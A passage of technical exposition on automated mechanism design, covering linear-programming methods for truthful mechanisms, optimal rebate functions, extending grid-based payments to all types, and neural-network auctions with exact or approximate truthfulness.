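Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed automated mechanism design, in which a computer creates a new mechanism for each setting. The allocation is then an unknown, along with the payments. Let x(w, o) be the probability of outcome o when the profile of reports is w. An agent's average value is linear in these probabilities, so honesty and participation are still linear constraints. If the designer accepts lotteries, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time for a fixed number of agents. If not, every x(w, o) must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which is much harder in general.

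The trade example from the previous section shows the difference. Let q(0, 1), q(0, 4) and q(3, 4) be the chances of trade at the three profiles of cost and value where trade is worthwhile. The honesty, participation and balance constraints together imply

3q(0, 1) + 3q(3, 4) ≤ 4q(0, 4).

So the lottery mechanism from that section, with its average gain of 4/3, is the best possible. Without lotteries, a mechanism can include only one of the two smaller trades and cannot do better than a posted price.

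Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the deterministic problem without payments is NP-complete. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) notes that finding the deterministic rule with the highest total value is hard even when only one agent reports a type. The problem is easy if payments are allowed and need not balance, because the designer can use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. Conitzer, who first set out the problem in 2015, asks whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best deterministic mechanism with dominant-strategy honesty, ex post participation and exact balance. This is unresolved even for two agents.

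In *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010) use a linear program to find the best lottery-based auction for selling one good to bidders with correlated values. With two bidders, some deterministic auction earns just as much, but Christos Papadimitriou and George Pierrakos showed that finding the best deterministic auction is NP-hard with three or more. Many bidders also make the linear program too large, so Dobzinski and colleagues run the best auction for only the two highest bidders, given the other bids. This always earns at least three-fifths of the maximum revenue.

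### Optimal rebates

When types fill an interval and the allocation rule is fixed and deterministic, an agent who gets an item pays the lowest value that would still have won it, minus a rebate that depends only on the others' reports. The designer chooses only the rebate function. *Optimal Payments in Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Domains* (Naroditskiy, Polukarov and Jennings, 2013) shows how to find the best one with a finite linear program, even though there are infinitely many types.

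Suppose one free item goes to the highest of three bidders with values between 0 and 1. Rebates cannot be negative or together exceed the price the winner pays, and the designer wants to maximize the fraction of the winner's value that the bidders as a group are guaranteed to keep. If the rebate function is linear, each constraint is linear in the values, so it holds for every profile if it holds at the corners of the set of profiles, where each value is 0 or 1. Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be a bidder's rebate when none, one or both of the other two bid 1.

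| Values | Total rebate cannot exceed the price | Amount the bidders keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3h₀ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | h₀ + 2h₁ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | h₂ |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3h₂ ≤ 1 | 3h₂ |

So h₀ and h₁ are zero, and the best h₂ is 1/3. The linear function with these values is the Bailey–Cavallo refund from the previous section, and it guarantees the group a third of the winner's value.

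With four bidders, the same program improves on that refund. Refunding each bidder a quarter of the second-highest bid among the others guarantees half of the value. The optimal rebate is two-sevenths of that bid minus one-seventh of the third-highest bid among the others, and it guarantees four-sevenths of the value. Hervé Moulin and, independently, Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer had found the general formula in 2009 by longer arguments.

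If the item has a production cost, the price is linear only within regions of the set of profiles. Naroditskiy and colleagues divide the set of profiles and the rebate function's domain into matching pieces, solve the program at all the pieces' corners, and join the solutions into a piecewise linear function. They prove that matching pieces exist when the rule only compares values with fixed numbers, and rules of this kind can approximate any rule if the grid of numbers is fine enough. The program can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and they leave open which other rules have matching pieces.

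### From a grid to every type

Payments that a computer finds for a list of types say nothing about an agent whose type is not on the list. Dobzinski and colleagues fill the gap, and Zuo (2017), in *Generalizing Virtual Values to Multidimensional Auctions*, restates their construction as a lemma for auctions of several goods. Suppose the payments satisfy DSIC and ex post IR on a grid of types that includes a type with value zero, who pays nothing. The extended mechanism follows the grid's outcomes and payments when every report is on the grid. Otherwise:

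- If one agent's report is off the grid, that agent gets the outcome and payment of whichever grid report suits its type best. The others get nothing and pay nothing.
- If two or more reports are off the grid, nobody gets or pays anything.

An agent whose rivals all report grid types gets the best item on a fixed menu, so lying cannot help. If any rival reports an off-grid type, the agent gets nothing, whatever it reports. Because the menu includes the zero type's entry, no agent loses by taking part.

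In the example where the buyer's value is 10 or 4, suppose the payments are 7 for the unit and 2 for a half chance of getting it. A buyer with value 7 would gain 0 from buying the unit and 1.5 from the half chance, so the mechanism assigns the half chance. It assigns nothing to a buyer with value 3.

The result is limited because the lemma extends the payments, but the menu determines what the new types get, and the designer may have wanted a different allocation. If a buyer with value 7 should get the unit with probability 3/4, no price for that lottery is compatible with the payments of 7 and 2, because the type with value 10 can then pay at most 6.25.

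The extension also performs badly when values are continuous. If two bidders' values can be any numbers, the auction will almost never have even one bidder on the grid, so it will almost never sell anything. It is exactly truthful, but its revenue on the grid does not indicate what it earns in practice. Balance also fails, because a single off-grid agent may pay while everyone else pays nothing.

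### Learned allocation rules

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) traces auctions trained as neural networks to RegretNet, a system by Paul Dütting and colleagues that maximises revenue minus a penalty for *regret*, the most an agent could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one network chooses the allocation and another often sets the payments. The penalty makes lying less profitable, but honesty is only approximately optimal.

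The type graph shows how much of the regret comes from the allocation. Allowing gains from lying of up to c lengthens every arc by c, and so lengthens a cycle of k arcs by kc. The smallest c for which payments exist is therefore the largest value of |original length|/k over all negative cycles. It is 3/3 = 1 for the x, y, z rule and 9/14 for the fair split. Further training of the payment network cannot push regret below this number unless the allocation changes.

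Several designs from 2026 obtain exact honesty by constraining the allocation instead. When a type is a single number, it is enough that the allocation f never falls as the bid b rises. An agent who would pay nothing at a bid of zero then pays

b·f(b) − ∫₀ᵇ f(z) dz.

*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) applies this formula to a classifier whose users bid for accuracy on their own cases. It proves that raising the weight on a case never lowers the classifier's accuracy on it, so the formula gives exact payments. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trains an allocation rule but no payment function, then checks that the rule is monotone.

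The formula is guaranteed to give truthful payments only when the allocation rule has been proved monotone. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies it to a learned rule that is only approximately monotone, so truthfulness is also approximate. The integral can also be slow to compute, because every point on the curve needs another run of the rule. *MIRT* (2026), which studies auctions for places in a feed of posts and advertisements, reports that the integration would be too slow to be practical for an earlier learned feed auction, which therefore used a payment network and a regret penalty.

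If the allocation rule is monotone and agents care only about averages, one extra run of the rule is enough to set an agent's payment. The designer draws a number z uniformly at random between 0 and the agent's bid b, then charges b·(f(b) − f(z)). The average charge equals the payment formula exactly, and the charge never exceeds b·f(b), the agent's bid for what it gets.

Menu-based mechanisms do not need the payment integral. If an agent's options and prices do not depend on its own report, and it always gets the option it prefers at those prices, truthful reporting is optimal even if the network is poorly trained. With several agents, the mechanism must also keep their choices compatible. One solution is to fix a list of outcomes for the whole group before the bids arrive, choose the outcome with the highest total value, and charge Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments calculated within the list.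 *MIRT* generates its whole range of feeds at once and is exactly truthful. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* cites other recent work that extends exact menu-based designs to auctions with very many possible bundles.
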